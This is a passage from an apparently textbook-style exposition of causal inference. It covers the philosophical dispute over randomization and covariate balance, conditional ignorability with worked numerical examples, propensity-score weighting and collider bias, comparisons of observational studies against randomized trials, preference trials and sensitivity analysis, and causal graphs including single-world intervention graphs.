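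*The role of causal criteria in causal inferences* reports the epidemiologist Sander Greenland's view that the estimate from a randomized trial, averaged over many hypothetical repetitions, equals the true effect. He adds that any single trial may still compare unlike groups, but a large enough trial makes a severe difference between them as improbable as desired.

### The dispute over balance

Some philosophers think this concession undermines the case for randomizing. Worrall (2002), in *What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?*, quotes the philosopher Ronald Giere's claim that randomized groups "are automatically controlled for ALL other factors". Worrall calls this claim, taken literally, "trivially unsustainable". The weaker claim that imbalances would be rare if investigators repeated the random division indefinitely is true, but Worrall thinks it doesn't help much because they randomize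 only once.

Worrall also argues that because there are indefinitely many possible causes, the chance that at least one is unbalanced may be high, even if each one is unlikely to be. He is right about the arithmetic. With 100 independent factors, each with a 5% chance of a serious imbalance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%.

Peter Urbach raised a more practical worry in a 1985 passage quoted in Uwe Saint-Mont's *Randomization does not help much, comparability does* (2013). He suggested that doctors may have adopted worthless treatments and discarded valuable ones because investigators followed the rules of randomization and didn't adjust for differences between trial groups that were already known to matter. In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, Deaton and Cartwright likewise deny that randomization equalizes everything except the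 treatment, and add that it doesn't automatically give a precise estimate.

The statistician Stephen Senn has replied to these arguments several times, most recently in *Randomisation in Clinical Trials* (2026), a paper for the Royal Statistical Society. Senn finds three errors in Worrall's argument from indefinitely many causes. First, Worrall counts the causes, when what matters is their combined effect, which can be finite even if there are infinitely many causes. Second, he ignores that the same causes make patients differ within each group, which lets investigators estimate how large a difference between groups chance would produce. Third, he overlooks the statement of uncertainty that accompanies any proper estimate.

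The first of these replies is especially clear in terms of potential outcomes. Age, genes, diet and every unknown cause of recovery can distort the comparison only through Y(0) and Y(1). If the treatment has no effect, these are equal for each patient and form a single column of zeros and ones. With 1,000 patients randomly split into two equal groups, the chance difference between the groups' averages in that column has a standard deviation of at most about 3 percentage points, whether recovery depends on ten causes or ten million. Worrall may be right that some cause is almost certainly unbalanced, but we can infer very little from this about the size of the error.

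Investigators can also state how large the error might be. Sandoval and colleagues derive intervals that, at any sample size, contain the average effect in at least 95% of random allocations. For an outcome between 0 and 1 and two equal groups, their simplest interval extends about 0.12 on either side of the estimate with 1,000 patients. With ten patients it extends about 1.2, which is too wide to be useful because ten patients provide so little information. The usual large-sample approximation gives a margin of about 0.06 for 1,000 patients with recovery rates of 60% and 40%, but it doesn't guarantee 95% coverage at any particular sample size.

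Senn goes further and argues that the standard analysis would be wrong if the groups were balanced. His example is an asthma trial in which some patients received two of the treatments on different occasions and others received only one of the two. Genetic differences between patients can affect a comparison of 37 patients who had one treatment with 37 who had the other, but not a comparison of 71 patients with themselves. The first comparison gives a much wider interval, and Senn regards both intervals as valid because the extra width allows for the differences between patients. Using the wider interval for patients compared with themselves would allow for differences that can't affect the result.

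Investigators still shouldn't ignore an imbalance they have noticed. Senn explains why with two dice, a red one for the patient's prognosis and a black one for what happens afterwards. Before anyone sees the dice, the probability that they total 10 is 1/12. If the red die shows 3 or less, the probability falls to 0, and if it shows 4 or more, it rises to 1/6. The figure of 1/12 is therefore appropriate only for someone who hasn't seen the red die. Similarly, investigators who find more steroid users in one arm of an asthma trial should compare treatments separately among users and non-users, then combine the results. This analysis answers Urbach's worry without abandoning random assignment.

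The critics' alternative, matching patients before assigning treatments, also has a practical problem. Senn points out that most trials enroll patients as they fall ill, so some finish before others start. Researchers can't match the first patient with someone who hasn't yet come to the clinic, or repeat the random division once treatment has begun.

The two sides disagree less than the tone of the debate suggests. Maziarz, in *Randomized experiments and causal inference*, reports that Deaton and Cartwright accept balance "in expectation" and reject Worrall's assumption that every factor has to be balanced. Maziarz defends a claim consistent with the two-line proof: randomization makes large differences in the combined influence of all other causes unlikely, and lets investigators calculate how unlikely. Worrall's objection refutes the claim that randomized groups are alike in every respect,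 but it does not refute ignorability, which does not require them to be. Larroulet Philippi, in *There Is Cause to Randomize*, similarly concludes that the critics' arguments do not entail that there is no reason to randomize.

The critics' point is strongest in small trials. Saint-Mont (2015) found in several simple mathematical models that considerable imbalance is typical in small and medium-sized samples. An investigator who knows that age matters a lot may therefore want to restrict the randomization so that the groups have similar ages. However, *Balancing Covariates in Randomized Experiments with the Gram-Schmidt Walk Design* (2019) describes a result by the statistician Wu that full randomization minimizes the worst-case mean squared error, the average squared distance between estimate and truth under the least favorable potential outcomes. Seeking balance on age gives up some of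 that protection, which is worthwhile if age does predict the outcome.

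## Independence given covariates, in trials and in observational studies

Outside trials, doctors usually give a drug more often to some kinds of patients than to others, so ignorability often fails. Investigators then usually rely on conditional ignorability, the weaker assumption that treatment is independent of the potential outcomes among patients with the same measured covariates L:

A ⊥ Y(a) | L for each treatment a.

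Economists call independence given covariates "unconfoundedness" or "selection on observables." Epidemiologists often call it "no unmeasured confounding," where a confounder is a variable that influences both treatment and outcome.

Suppose an illness is severe in 500 patients and mild in another 500. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

| Group | Patients | Recovered | Recovery rate |
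|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| Severe, untreated | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Mild, treated | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Mild, untreated | 400 | 280 | 70% |

In total, 240 of the 500 treated patients recovered (48%), compared with 300 of the 500 untreated (60%). The crude difference is −0.12, even though treated patients did better than untreated ones in both severity groups. It is negative because most of the treated were severe cases and most of the untreated were mild.

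### Standardization

Under conditional ignorability, the distribution of each potential outcome follows in three lines, where Σₗ means a sum over all values l of the covariates:

P(Y(a) = y) = Σₗ P(Y(a) = y | L = l) P(L = l)

= Σₗ P(Y(a) = y | A = a, L = l) P(L = l)

= Σₗ P(Y = y | A = a, L = l) P(L = l).

The first line splits the population into covariate groups and averages over them, a step that holds for any distribution. The second line replaces each covariate group with those of its members who received treatment a, which requires conditional ignorability. The third line replaces potential outcomes with observed ones, by consistency. The result is the standardization formula, the simplest case of Robins's g-formula, which also covers treatments repeated over time.

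In the example, half the patients are severe cases, so

P(Y(1) = 1) = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60,

P(Y(0) = 1) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.45,

and the average effect is +0.15. The crude comparison uses the same four recovery rates with the wrong weights. It weights the treated by their own mix of 80% severe and 20% mild, which gives 0.48, and the untreated by the opposite mix, which gives 0.60.

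The second line also requires positivity, which now means that each treatment has a non-zero probability in every covariate group that occurs. If doctors treated every severe case, the recovery rate among untreated severe patients would be undefined because there would be no such patients. The rate at which severe patients would recover without treatment could then be anything from 0 to 1, so P(Y(0) = 1) could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.85 and the average effect anywhere from −0.25 to 0.25. More records from the same doctors would not narrow these ranges. An analyst could still report the effect among mild cases, or guess the missing rate from a statistical model, but that guess would depend on the model's assumptions because no untreated severe patients were observed.

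Positivity gets harder to satisfy as the number of covariates grows. Ten yes-or-no covariates produce 1,024 groups, and in a study of 1,000 patients many of those groups will be empty or contain only one treatment. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, describe the usual remedy of comparing patients who have similar propensity scores, which goes back to a 1983 paper by Rosenbaum and Rubin. The propensity score is the probability of treatment given L, here 0.8 for severe cases and 0.2 for mild ones. Such comparisons work because if ignorability holds given all the covariates, it also holds given the score alone.

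They can also use the score to weight each patient by one divided by the probability of the treatment that patient received. The 400 treated severe cases count 1.25 times each and the 100 treated mild cases count five times each, so each group represents 500 people. The weighted number of recoveries among the treated is 160 × 1.25 + 80 × 5 = 600 out of 1,000, the same 0.60 as before. Weighting and standardization always agree when the analyst knows the exact proportions. With estimated scores and many covariates they can differ, and scores close to 0 or 1 make the weighted estimate unstable because a few patients then count hundreds of times.

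### The effect on the treated

Sometimes the average effect over everyone is of little interest. Imbens and Xu's main example is a job-training program for people with very poor prospects of finding work, and they see little sense in asking what it would do for people with stable jobs and high earnings. The effect on the treated averages only over those who received the treatment:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1] = E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 1].

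By consistency, the first term on the right is the recorded mean among the treated, 0.48 in the example. Only the second term is counterfactual. To find it, we apply the untreated recovery rates to the treated group's mix of severe and mild cases:

E[Y(0) | A = 1] = Σₗ E[Y | A = 0, L = l] P(L = l | A = 1) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.30.

The effect on the treated is 0.48 − 0.30 = +0.18. It is larger than the average effect because doctors gave the drug mostly to severe cases, which it helps more (20 points versus 10).

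This calculation uses A ⊥ Y(0) | L but not A ⊥ Y(1) | L, because it doesn't require knowing how untreated patients would have done with the drug. It also needs only half of the positivity condition. Patients with any value of L that occurs among the treated must have some chance of going untreated, but values that occur among the untreated need not occur among the treated.

The difference matters when doctors are good at picking out the patients who will respond. Suppose that within each severity group the treated and the untreated would recover at the same rate without the drug, but the drug would have no effect on the patients whom doctors left untreated. The recorded data would stay the same, and the effect on the treated would still be 0.18. But the effect on the untreated would be 0, so the average effect would be 0.09 rather than the standardized figure of 0.15.

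### Randomizing within groups

An investigator could produce the table of 1,000 patients by assigning treatment with two weighted coins, one that lands heads 80% of the time for severe cases and one that lands heads 20% of the time for mild cases. The argument from the coin then applies within each severity group, so the design guarantees conditional ignorability and positivity. *When Is Causal Inference Possible?* (2025) notes that blocked randomization, in which investigators randomize separately within groups of similar patients, also satisfies the assumption. The investigator still has to adjust for severity, because the crude difference in this trial is also −0.12, which is wrong. It would have been right if the investigator had used the same coin for everyone.

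If the same 1,000 records came from ordinary practice, the formula would again give 0.15. But the calculation would now rely on the claim that, among equally severe cases, doctors' choice of whom to treat was unrelated to patients' chances of recovery. A two-point severity scale may leave out a lot of what a doctor sees. Similarly, *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) points out that a study of air pollution and asthma can violate the independence assumption if it omits socioeconomic status or a good proxy for it.

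The records can't show whether conditional ignorability holds, because it holds in some completions of the table that agree with every record and fails in others. In one such completion, every patient has the same outcome with and without the drug, so the average effect is 0. Conditional ignorability fails there because 40% of the treated severe cases would have recovered without the drug, compared with 20% of the untreated severe cases. Another completion satisfies conditional ignorability and has an average effect of 0.15.

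As long as positivity holds, data on L, treatment and outcome cannot contradict conditional ignorability. One can always fill in each patient's missing outcome by drawing at random from the recorded outcomes of patients with the same L who received the other treatment. In a large population, the completed table will satisfy conditional ignorability. Evidence against the assumption must come from elsewhere, such as a trial, knowledge of how people got their treatment, or an extra outcome that the treatment could not have affected.

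### Covariates that destroy independence

Independence that holds without a covariate can fail once we condition on it, so investigators should not automatically adjust for everything they can measure.

Imagine a drug that has no effect and 400 people, 100 for each combination of worried or calm and frail or robust. Worried people take the drug 80% of the time and calm people 20% of the time. Only robust people recover. Worry is unrelated to frailty, so treatment is independent of the potential outcomes and the crude comparison correctly shows no effect. Now suppose an analyst adjusts for whether people saw a specialist in the previous year, which everyone who was worried or frail did and nobody else.

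| Group | Recovered, treated | Recovered, untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Saw a specialist | 80 of 180 (44%) | 20 of 120 (17%) |
| Did not see a specialist | 20 of 20 (100%) | 80 of 80 (100%) |

Robust people who saw a specialist must have gone because they were worried, and worried people usually take the drug. Treatment and robustness are therefore associated among people who saw a specialist, although they are independent in the whole population. Standardizing over the two groups makes the useless drug appear to have a benefit of 21 percentage points.

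The visit to the specialist happened before treatment, so a rule of adjusting for everything measured beforehand would not have prevented the error. Adjusting for covariates measured after treatment is even riskier, and Imbens and Xu cite Rosenbaum's 1984 warning about it. In a randomized trial of a fever-reducing drug, for example, treated patients who are still feverish on the third day have a fever that persisted despite the drug. They are probably sicker than the feverish patients in the control group, so comparing the two would undo the randomization.

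It is less clear how much the specialist problem matters in practice. It arises only when a covariate shares one cause with treatment and a different cause with the outcome, and the error is small unless these connections are strong. In the comparisons with trials described next, investigators went wrong more often by measuring too few covariates than by adjusting for one of this kind.

### LaLonde's comparison

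The most direct way to test whether covariates make groups comparable is to check whether an observational analysis gives the same answer as a randomized trial. The economist Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 with the National Supported Work program, which gave people with very poor job prospects up to 12 months of training. The program had assigned applicants at random, so its control group showed what participants would have earned without training. LaLonde replaced that control group with people from two national surveys. This tested whether covariates could account for the difference in Y(0) between participants and everybody else.

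The test was hard because men in the experiment had earned about $3,000 on average in 1975, before the training, while men in the two survey groups had earned about $14,000 and $19,000. As Imbens and Xu recount, the experimental estimate of the effect on men's 1978 earnings was about $886. LaLonde's adjusted estimates from the surveys varied widely and were often large and negative.

In 1999, Dehejia and Wahba reached a far more optimistic conclusion. They used a subset of the men whose 1974 earnings were also on record, discarded survey respondents who didn't resemble the participants, and came close to the subset's experimental estimate of $1,794.

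Imbens and Xu reanalyzed these data with ten modern methods. With the larger survey, the raw difference in earnings was −$8,497, but after adjustment all the estimates were positive and several were close to $1,794. With the smaller survey, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. When they restricted the smaller survey's comparison to similar men, for whom the experimental estimate was $306, all the estimates were negative but too imprecise to rule out $306.

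They then ran a placebo test, estimating the training's effect on 1975 earnings, which must be zero because the training began after 1975. Yet when they adjusted for 1974 earnings and the other covariates, every method gave a large negative estimate. This could mean that 1975 earnings are an important confounder, which the main analysis adjusts for, or that participants differed in ways nobody measured. In either case the test does not support ignorability, and the close match obtained with the larger survey looks partly like luck. For men with particular characteristics, the estimates from that survey ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, compared with −$236 to $3,817 in the experiment, so large errors in opposite directions must have partly cancelled in the average.

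Observational data can do better on such a test. Imbens and Xu also reanalyzed a survey of Massachusetts lottery players, which recorded six years of earnings before the win. Winners of large prizes differed from winners of small ones, perhaps because they had bought more tickets, but the placebo tests strongly supported ignorability given the earlier earnings.

### Randomizing people to choose

LaLonde's survey respondents and his participants differed in how they came to be treated or not, but they also lived in different places and answered different questionnaires. Shadish, Clark and Steiner (2008), in *Can Nonrandomized Experiments Yield Accurate Answers?*, removed these other differences by randomly assigning 445 psychology students to either a randomized experiment or one in which they chose their own training. The 235 students in the randomized experiment were randomly assigned to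 15 minutes of training in either mathematics or vocabulary. Of the 210 who chose for themselves, 131 picked vocabulary. Everyone attended the same sessions and took the same tests.

| Estimate of the training's effect | Mathematics score | Vocabulary score |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized students | 4.01 | 8.25 |
| Students who chose, unadjusted | 5.01 | 9.00 |
| Students who chose, adjusted for all useful covariates by regression | 3.85 | 8.21 |
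| Students who chose, adjusted for sex, age, marital status and ethnicity | 4.84 | 8.77 |

Regression on a rich set of covariates, including earlier test scores and how much students liked mathematics, removed 84% of the bias in mathematics and 94% in vocabulary. Adjusting for commonly available demographic covariates removed only 17% and 30%. An analyst with only the demographic covariates would not have detected the remaining bias, because the groups were well balanced on those covariates after adjustment.

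The result gives some support to conditional ignorability when investigators have thought in advance about why people choose a treatment. But the bias was small even before adjustment, and Shadish and colleagues report only borderline evidence that the two experiments differed. A student's choice between two 15-minute lessons is also much simpler than a doctor's choice of drug.

### Drug trials and insurance claims

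The RCT-DUPLICATE initiative made a similar comparison for medications. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports its attempts to reproduce 32 drug trials using American insurance claims. For each trial, the investigators registered a protocol before looking at outcomes, selected patients who met the trial's entry criteria, and matched users of the two drugs on more than 100 characteristics. The database estimate fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval in 66% of cases, and the correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.82.

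These figures reflect favorable conditions, since the investigators picked trials they expected to be able to reproduce. Among the 16 trials whose design they copied closely, 88% of estimates fell within the trial's interval, compared with 50% among the other 16. They made this division after seeing how the project had gone, so it is weaker evidence than the overall figures.

Some individual results are more informative than the totals. The table gives hazard ratios, which are below 1 if the outcome occurred at a lower rate with the drug under study.

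| Trial | Illness | Trial result | Database, crude | Database, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER | Diabetes | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| EMPA-REG | Diabetes | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| SAVOR-TIMI | Diabetes | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| HORIZON-PFT | Osteoporosis | 0.59 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| ROCKET AF | Atrial fibrillation | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| IMPACT | Chronic lung disease | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

Adjustment removed most of the bias in LEADER and EMPA-REG, and about half of it in SAVOR-TIMI. In ROCKET AF it moved the estimate slightly away from the trial's.

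Conditional ignorability probably failed when investigators used insurance claims to emulate SAVOR-TIMI, a trial that compared a newer diabetes drug with a placebo. In place of the placebo group, they used people starting a much cheaper, older class of drugs. They expected users of the newer drug to be better off in ways that claims don't record. In all three trials with this problem, the newer drug looked better in the claims database than in the trial.

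The IMPACT trial is harder to interpret. Its patients had to stop their existing maintenance treatment on entry, which can make lung disease flare up temporarily, while patients in ordinary practice did not have to stop theirs. The database study may therefore have measured the effect of a different treatment, a consistency problem that adjusting for covariates could not fix.

The same ambiguity affects a disagreement about hormone therapy after menopause. The observational Nurses' Health Study found that the therapy protected against coronary heart disease, whereas the Women's Health Initiative, a randomized trial, found that it did harm. Jennifer Hill, in a comment printed with the Shadish study, notes that the women in the observational study had started hormones sooner after menopause than the women in the trial. A mismatch with a trial is therefore evidence against the observational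 study's assumptions as a whole, not against ignorability specifically.

### Comparisons since 2025

More recent comparisons are similarly mixed. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) pairs an experiment on a new product feature with a nonrandomized sample of users. The adjusted observational estimates correctly showed which users and devices the feature affected most, but they got the size of the effects wrong, with the same persistent bias in every subgroup.

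*Target trial emulation studies in oncology* reports results that look more favorable. It compared ten cancer trials with observational studies designed to imitate them, and all ten pairs agreed by the same kind of criterion that RCT-DUPLICATE used. But the criterion is lenient when trials are small. In one pair, the hazard ratio was 0.61 in the trial and 1.11 in the observational study, which suggests harm rather than benefit. The pair still counts as an agreement because the trial's confidence interval runs from 0.33 to 1.11.

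These comparisons don't show how often conditional ignorability holds in general, because researchers choose which trials to imitate, usually ones with good data, and small trials can't detect moderate bias. But in the successful ones, the investigators had measured the things that drive people's choices, such as earlier earnings, earlier test scores or a detailed medical history.

### Preference trials

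A preference trial can test the assumption more directly. Investigators record C, the treatment each person would take if left alone, and then assign treatment A at random. They can then check whether, among people with the same L and the same assigned treatment, those who wanted the drug have the same distribution of outcomes as those who did not. An observational study does not allow this check because A equals C, so nobody sees how people fare under a treatment they would not have chosen.

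Suppose 1,000 patients like those in the severity example enter such a trial, and half of each severity group is randomly assigned the drug. Of the 250 severe cases who get it, about 200 would have chosen it and 50 would not. If C is ignorable given severity, about 40% of each of these two groups should recover. If the drug helps only the people who would choose it, as in the earlier example where the average effect was 0.09, the recovery rates should be 40% among those who would have chosen it and 20% among the rest. That difference is about three times its standard error, so a trial of this size would probably detect it.

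Some preference trials, such as the one by Shadish and colleagues, don't ask people which treatment they prefer before randomizing them to an arm where a coin assigns the treatment or an arm where they choose it. The coin arm then includes both people who would have chosen the drug and people who would not, and analysts can't tell them apart. If the drug helps only the people who would choose it, severe cases on the drug recover at a rate of 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 36% in this arm, compared with 40% in the arm where people choose. With two treatments, analysts can use the 36% to work out the 20% recovery rate among those who would not choose the drug. But the observed gap between the arms is only 4 points, which analysts could easily miss in a trial of this size.

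Asking people what they would choose creates a different problem, because they don't always do what they say. Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues (2019), in *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials*, studied political television with 3,023 American adults. They asked everyone which program they would watch, then randomly decided who would be assigned a program and who would choose one. Treating a stated preference as if it were C assumes that people who say they would choose a program have the same average potential outcomes as people who actually choose it. The real choices allow a partial check of this assumption. But with three or more treatments, they don't fully identify the effects without it, so Knox and colleagues derive bounds.

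Little, Long and Lin analyzed the Shadish data as a preference trial in another comment on the study. Before adjustment, they estimated that vocabulary training added 8.7 points to the vocabulary scores of students who preferred it and 6.5 points to those of students who preferred mathematics. After adjustment for the covariates, both estimates were about 8.3. We would expect this under conditional ignorability, but the unadjusted gap of 2.2 points had a standard error of 2.0, so the analysis had little power to detect a violation.

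Investigators can also construct an observational study from a preference trial by discarding everyone whose random assignment didn't match their preference. Everyone who remains received the treatment they preferred, as they would have if they had chosen it themselves. *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) uses data that Keller and colleagues prepared in this way from another trial of mathematics and vocabulary training. One method of adjustment recovered the randomized result, while inverse probability weighting gave an estimate far from it, with wide intervals. Both methods used the same observational records, so a failure to match a trial may also come from the method of estimation.

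All these designs assume that people fare equally well under a treatment whether they chose it or were randomly assigned to it, which is again a matter of consistency. They also need people who will accept random assignment. Shadish and colleagues describe an earlier preference trial, on managing heart disease in older women, in which nearly two-thirds of those initially assigned refused to take part on those terms. For smoking, no ethics committee would approve random assignment.

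### A worked sensitivity analysis

When no trial is available, investigators can ask how badly conditional ignorability would have to fail to change their conclusion. Return to the 1,000 patients from ordinary practice and the effect on the treated. Let δ be the difference, within each severity group, between the recovery rates that the treated and the untreated would have had without the drug:

δ = E[Y(0) | A = 1, L = l] − E[Y(0) | A = 0, L = l].

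Ignorability for Y(0) implies that δ is 0. If it is not, the treated would have recovered without the drug at a rate of 0.30 + δ instead of 0.30, so the effect on the treated is

0.48 − (0.30 + δ) = 0.18 − δ.

The average effect also depends on how the untreated would have done with the drug. If the treated have an advantage of δ over the untreated both with and without the drug, the average effect is 0.15 − δ.

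| δ | Effect on the treated | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 0.15 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.18 | 0 | −0.03 |

The records barely constrain δ, so the investigator has to judge which values are plausible. The sign of δ is often easier to judge than its size. If doctors gave the drug to patients who looked sicker in ways that the two-point severity scale misses, δ is negative and the estimate understates the drug's benefit. If they withheld it from patients they thought too frail to tolerate it, δ is positive and the estimate overstates the benefit.

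A measured covariate can help readers judge how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be. The product-release study similarly compares a hypothetical unmeasured confounder with its strongest measured one. In the example, if nobody got the drug, severity alone would make the treated recover 30 percentage points less often than the untreated (0.30 against 0.60). An unmeasured factor would need to produce a gap 60% as large in the opposite direction to explain away the whole effect on the treated.

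We can also split δ into two quantities a doctor might know something about. Suppose the unmeasured factor is frailty, and within each severity group it lowers the chance of recovering without the drug by 40 percentage points. Then δ is 0.4 times the difference in the prevalence of frailty between the untreated and the treated. For δ to reach 0.18, frailty would have to be 45 percentage points more common among the untreated, for example 55% against 10%. Reviewing the full medical notes of a few dozen patients would probably reveal a difference that large.

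## Markov assumptions for several variables and repeated treatments

In the severity example, doctors made one treatment decision after all the covariates were fixed. Many treatments continue for months or years, and each stage can change the covariates that influence the next. *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies* considers workers exposed to a suspected hazard on the job. Disabled workers tend to leave, which ends their exposure, and they are also more likely to die. Investigators therefore have reason to adjust for leaving work. But if the hazard disables people, leaving work is also an effect of earlier exposure, and adjusting for an effect of treatment can create bias. To solve this problem, investigators need Markov assumptions about a whole system of variables, which they usually draw as a graph.

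### Causal graphs and d-separation

In a causal graph, the parents of Y, or its direct causes, are the variables with arrows into Y, and its descendants are the variables that can be reached from Y by following arrows. The graph must be acyclic, meaning that following arrows never leads from a variable back to itself. Feedback over time is still allowed, because a patient's blood pressure in March and in April count as two variables. *Interpretable Causal Graphical Models for Equilibrium Systems with Confounding* (Teh, Sadeghi and Soo, 2026) uses a larger class of graphs, which also has edges without arrowheads, for systems that have settled into an equilibrium where variables depend on each other symmetrically.

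The ordinary Markov assumption for a directed acyclic graph is that the joint distribution is a product with one factor for each variable, given its parents:

P(v₁, …, vₖ) = P(v₁ | parents of V₁) × … × P(vₖ | parents of Vₖ).

Suppose a drug A affects the risk of a stroke Y only by lowering blood pressure M, and the three variables have no common causes. The graph is A → M → Y, and

P(a, m, y) = P(a) P(m | a) P(y | m).

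Any three variables satisfy P(a, m, y) = P(a) P(m | a) P(y | m, a), so the assumption only removes a from the last factor. If each variable takes two values, an unrestricted distribution has seven free numbers and this one has five. By contrast, the graph for the severity example connects every pair of variables, with arrows from L to A, from L to Y and from A to Y, so it puts no restriction on the records. This agrees with the earlier result that the records cannot contradict conditional ignorability.

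The product implies many independences besides the obvious ones, and Judea Pearl's criterion of d-separation finds them from the graph alone. A path between two variables is any chain of arrows that connects them, whichever way the arrows point. A variable on the path is a collider if the arrows on both sides point into it. A set of variables Z blocks a path if

- Z contains a non-collider on the path, or
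- the path has a collider that is not in Z and has no descendant in Z.

If Z blocks every path between X and Y, it d-separates them, and X ⊥ Y | Z holds in every distribution that factorizes according to the graph. If some path stays open, X and Y are dependent given Z in at least some of these distributions, though in others the associations along different paths may cancel out.

Two earlier examples illustrate the rules. In the school, the only path was shoe size ← age → reading. Age is not a collider, so the path is open until we condition on age. In the example of worry and frailty, the path was

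treatment ← worry → specialist visit ← frailty → recovery.

The visit to the specialist is a collider, so adjusting for it opens the path, which is otherwise blocked. That is why adjustment made a useless drug look helpful. Adjusting for worry as well would have blocked the path again.

### Counterfactuals for a whole system

Ignorability can't be read from an ordinary causal graph because Y(a) does not appear on it. Richardson (2022) calls this the "elephant in the room" in his lecture slides, *Introduction to Potential Outcomes*. To connect graphs with potential outcomes, we first need potential outcomes for every variable in the system.

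Shpitser and colleagues start with what they call one-step-ahead counterfactuals. Each is the value a variable would have if all its direct causes were set to particular values. In the severity example, these are L, which has no causes on the graph; A(l), the treatment a patient would receive with severity l; and Y(a, l), the outcome the patient would have with treatment a and severity l. If the three variables each take two values, each patient has seven of these counterfactuals: one for L, two for A and four for Y.

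Every other counterfactual follows by recursive substitution, the procedure used earlier to prove consistency. The substitution always ends because the graph has no cycles.

Consider a severely ill patient (L = 1) whose doctor prescribes the drug in severe cases but not in mild ones, so A(1) = 1 and A(0) = 0. If severely ill, the patient recovers only with the drug, so Y(1, 1) = 1 and Y(0, 1) = 0. If mildly ill, the patient recovers either way.

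| Quantity | Substitution | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment received | A = A(L) = A(1) | 1 |
| Observed outcome | Y = Y(A, L) = Y(1, 1) | 1 |
| Outcome without the drug | Y(0, L) = Y(0, 1) | 0 |
| Outcome if the illness had been mild | Y(A(0), 0) = Y(0, 0) | 1 |

The last row involves two changes, because the doctor would not have prescribed the drug for a mild illness.

Besides consistency, recursive substitution implies causal irrelevance, which means that an intervention does not change a variable if it can affect that variable only through others whose values are already fixed. In the blood pressure example, Y(a, m) = Y(m), because the drug has no further effect once someone has set the blood pressure. Both properties hold for each individual and do not involve probabilities.

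### The single-world model

The single-world model adds the probabilistic assumption. For each fixed assignment of values to all the variables, it requires the corresponding one-step-ahead counterfactuals to be mutually independent. In the severity example, this means that for each l and a,

L, A(l) and Y(a, l) are mutually independent.

Robins introduced the model in 1986, and its technical name is FFRCISTG, for "finest fully randomized causally interpretable structured tree graph."

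Conditional ignorability follows quickly. Among patients with L = l, recursive substitution gives A = A(l) and Y(a) = Y(a, l). So

P(A = a*, Y(a) = y | L = l) = P(A(l) = a*, Y(a, l) = y | L = l) = P(A(l) = a*) P(Y(a, l) = y).

The probability splits into one factor for treatment and one for the potential outcome, which is what A ⊥ Y(a) | L means.

The assumption is called single-world because all its variables belong to one hypothetical situation, in which severity is l and treatment is a. It does not restrict how Y(1, l) is related to Y(0, l), and neither does a model with independent errors. But a model with independent errors requires the treatment a patient would get if severely ill to be independent of their outcome if mildly ill, which the single-world assumption does not.

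Shpitser and colleagues describe an experiment that could test the single-world assumption in principle. The investigator records a patient's severity and immediately changes it to l. The investigator then records the treatment the patient is about to take, replaces it with a, and records the outcome. This gives L, A(l) and Y(a, l) for the same patient, so the investigator can check whether they are independent across patients.

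Richardson suggests a way to observe which treatment a patient would take and then give them a different one. As soon as the patient swallows a pill, an investigator gives a harmless emetic that brings it back up before any of the drug reaches the bloodstream. The patient's natural value of treatment is 1, but their outcome is Y(0). Nobody has a comparable way to change the severity of an illness, so for many graphs the full experiment is only a thought experiment.

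### Splitting the treatment node

A single-world intervention graph, or SWIG, shows the independences that the single-world model implies for a particular intervention. Richardson and Robins construct it in two steps in their short primer, *Single World Intervention Graphs*. They first split each treatment into a random half, A, the natural value, and a fixed half, a, the imposed value. The random half keeps the arrows into the treatment, and the fixed half keeps the arrows out of it. They then relabel every descendant of the fixed half as a potential outcome.

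For the severity example, the result is

A ← L → Y(a) ← a.

The natural value A no longer has an arrow to the outcome, because the patient receives a instead. The only remaining path between A and Y(a) goes through L, which is not a collider, so conditioning on L blocks it. We can therefore read off

A ⊥ Y(a) | L.

If treatment had been assigned by a coin flip, there would be no arrow from L to A. No path would connect A with Y(a), so A ⊥ Y(a) would hold without conditioning.

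The fixed half a is a constant, so it blocks any path that passes through it. The fixed half also shows which variables the intervention affects. Each value of a has its own SWIG, so Y(0) and Y(1) never appear on the same graph.

Pearl's back-door criterion uses the original graph instead. An analyst deletes the arrows out of treatment, checks that the covariates d-separate treatment from outcome in the remaining graph, and checks that no covariate is a descendant of treatment. Richardson and Robins show that their criterion and Pearl's always agree, but they argue that node splitting better explains why adjustment works. Deleting the arrows out of treatment gives a graph in which treatment has no effect, and it is not obvious why an independence in that graph should justify adjustment when treatment does have an effect.

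The separate rule about descendants also becomes unnecessary. Consider again the randomized trial of a fever-reducing drug. Let F be fever on the third day, and let H be a patient's general health, which nobody measured and which affects both fever and recovery. In the SWIG, no arrows touch A, and the rest of the graph includes

F(a) ← H → Y(a).

So A ⊥ Y(a) | F(a) holds, but this doesn't justify adjusting for the recorded fever, F. F equals F(1) for treated patients and F(0) for untreated ones, and the SWIG for a single value of a does not contain that mixture. The label F(a) shows that treatment affects the covariate.

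These conclusions depend on the graph being right, particularly about the arrows it leaves out. Richardson and Robins acknowledge that doctors and epidemiologists sometimes strongly suspect that treated and untreated patients aren't comparable but don't know enough to draw a graph. In such cases they would start by asking whether the ignorability condition itself is plausible.

### The local Markov property

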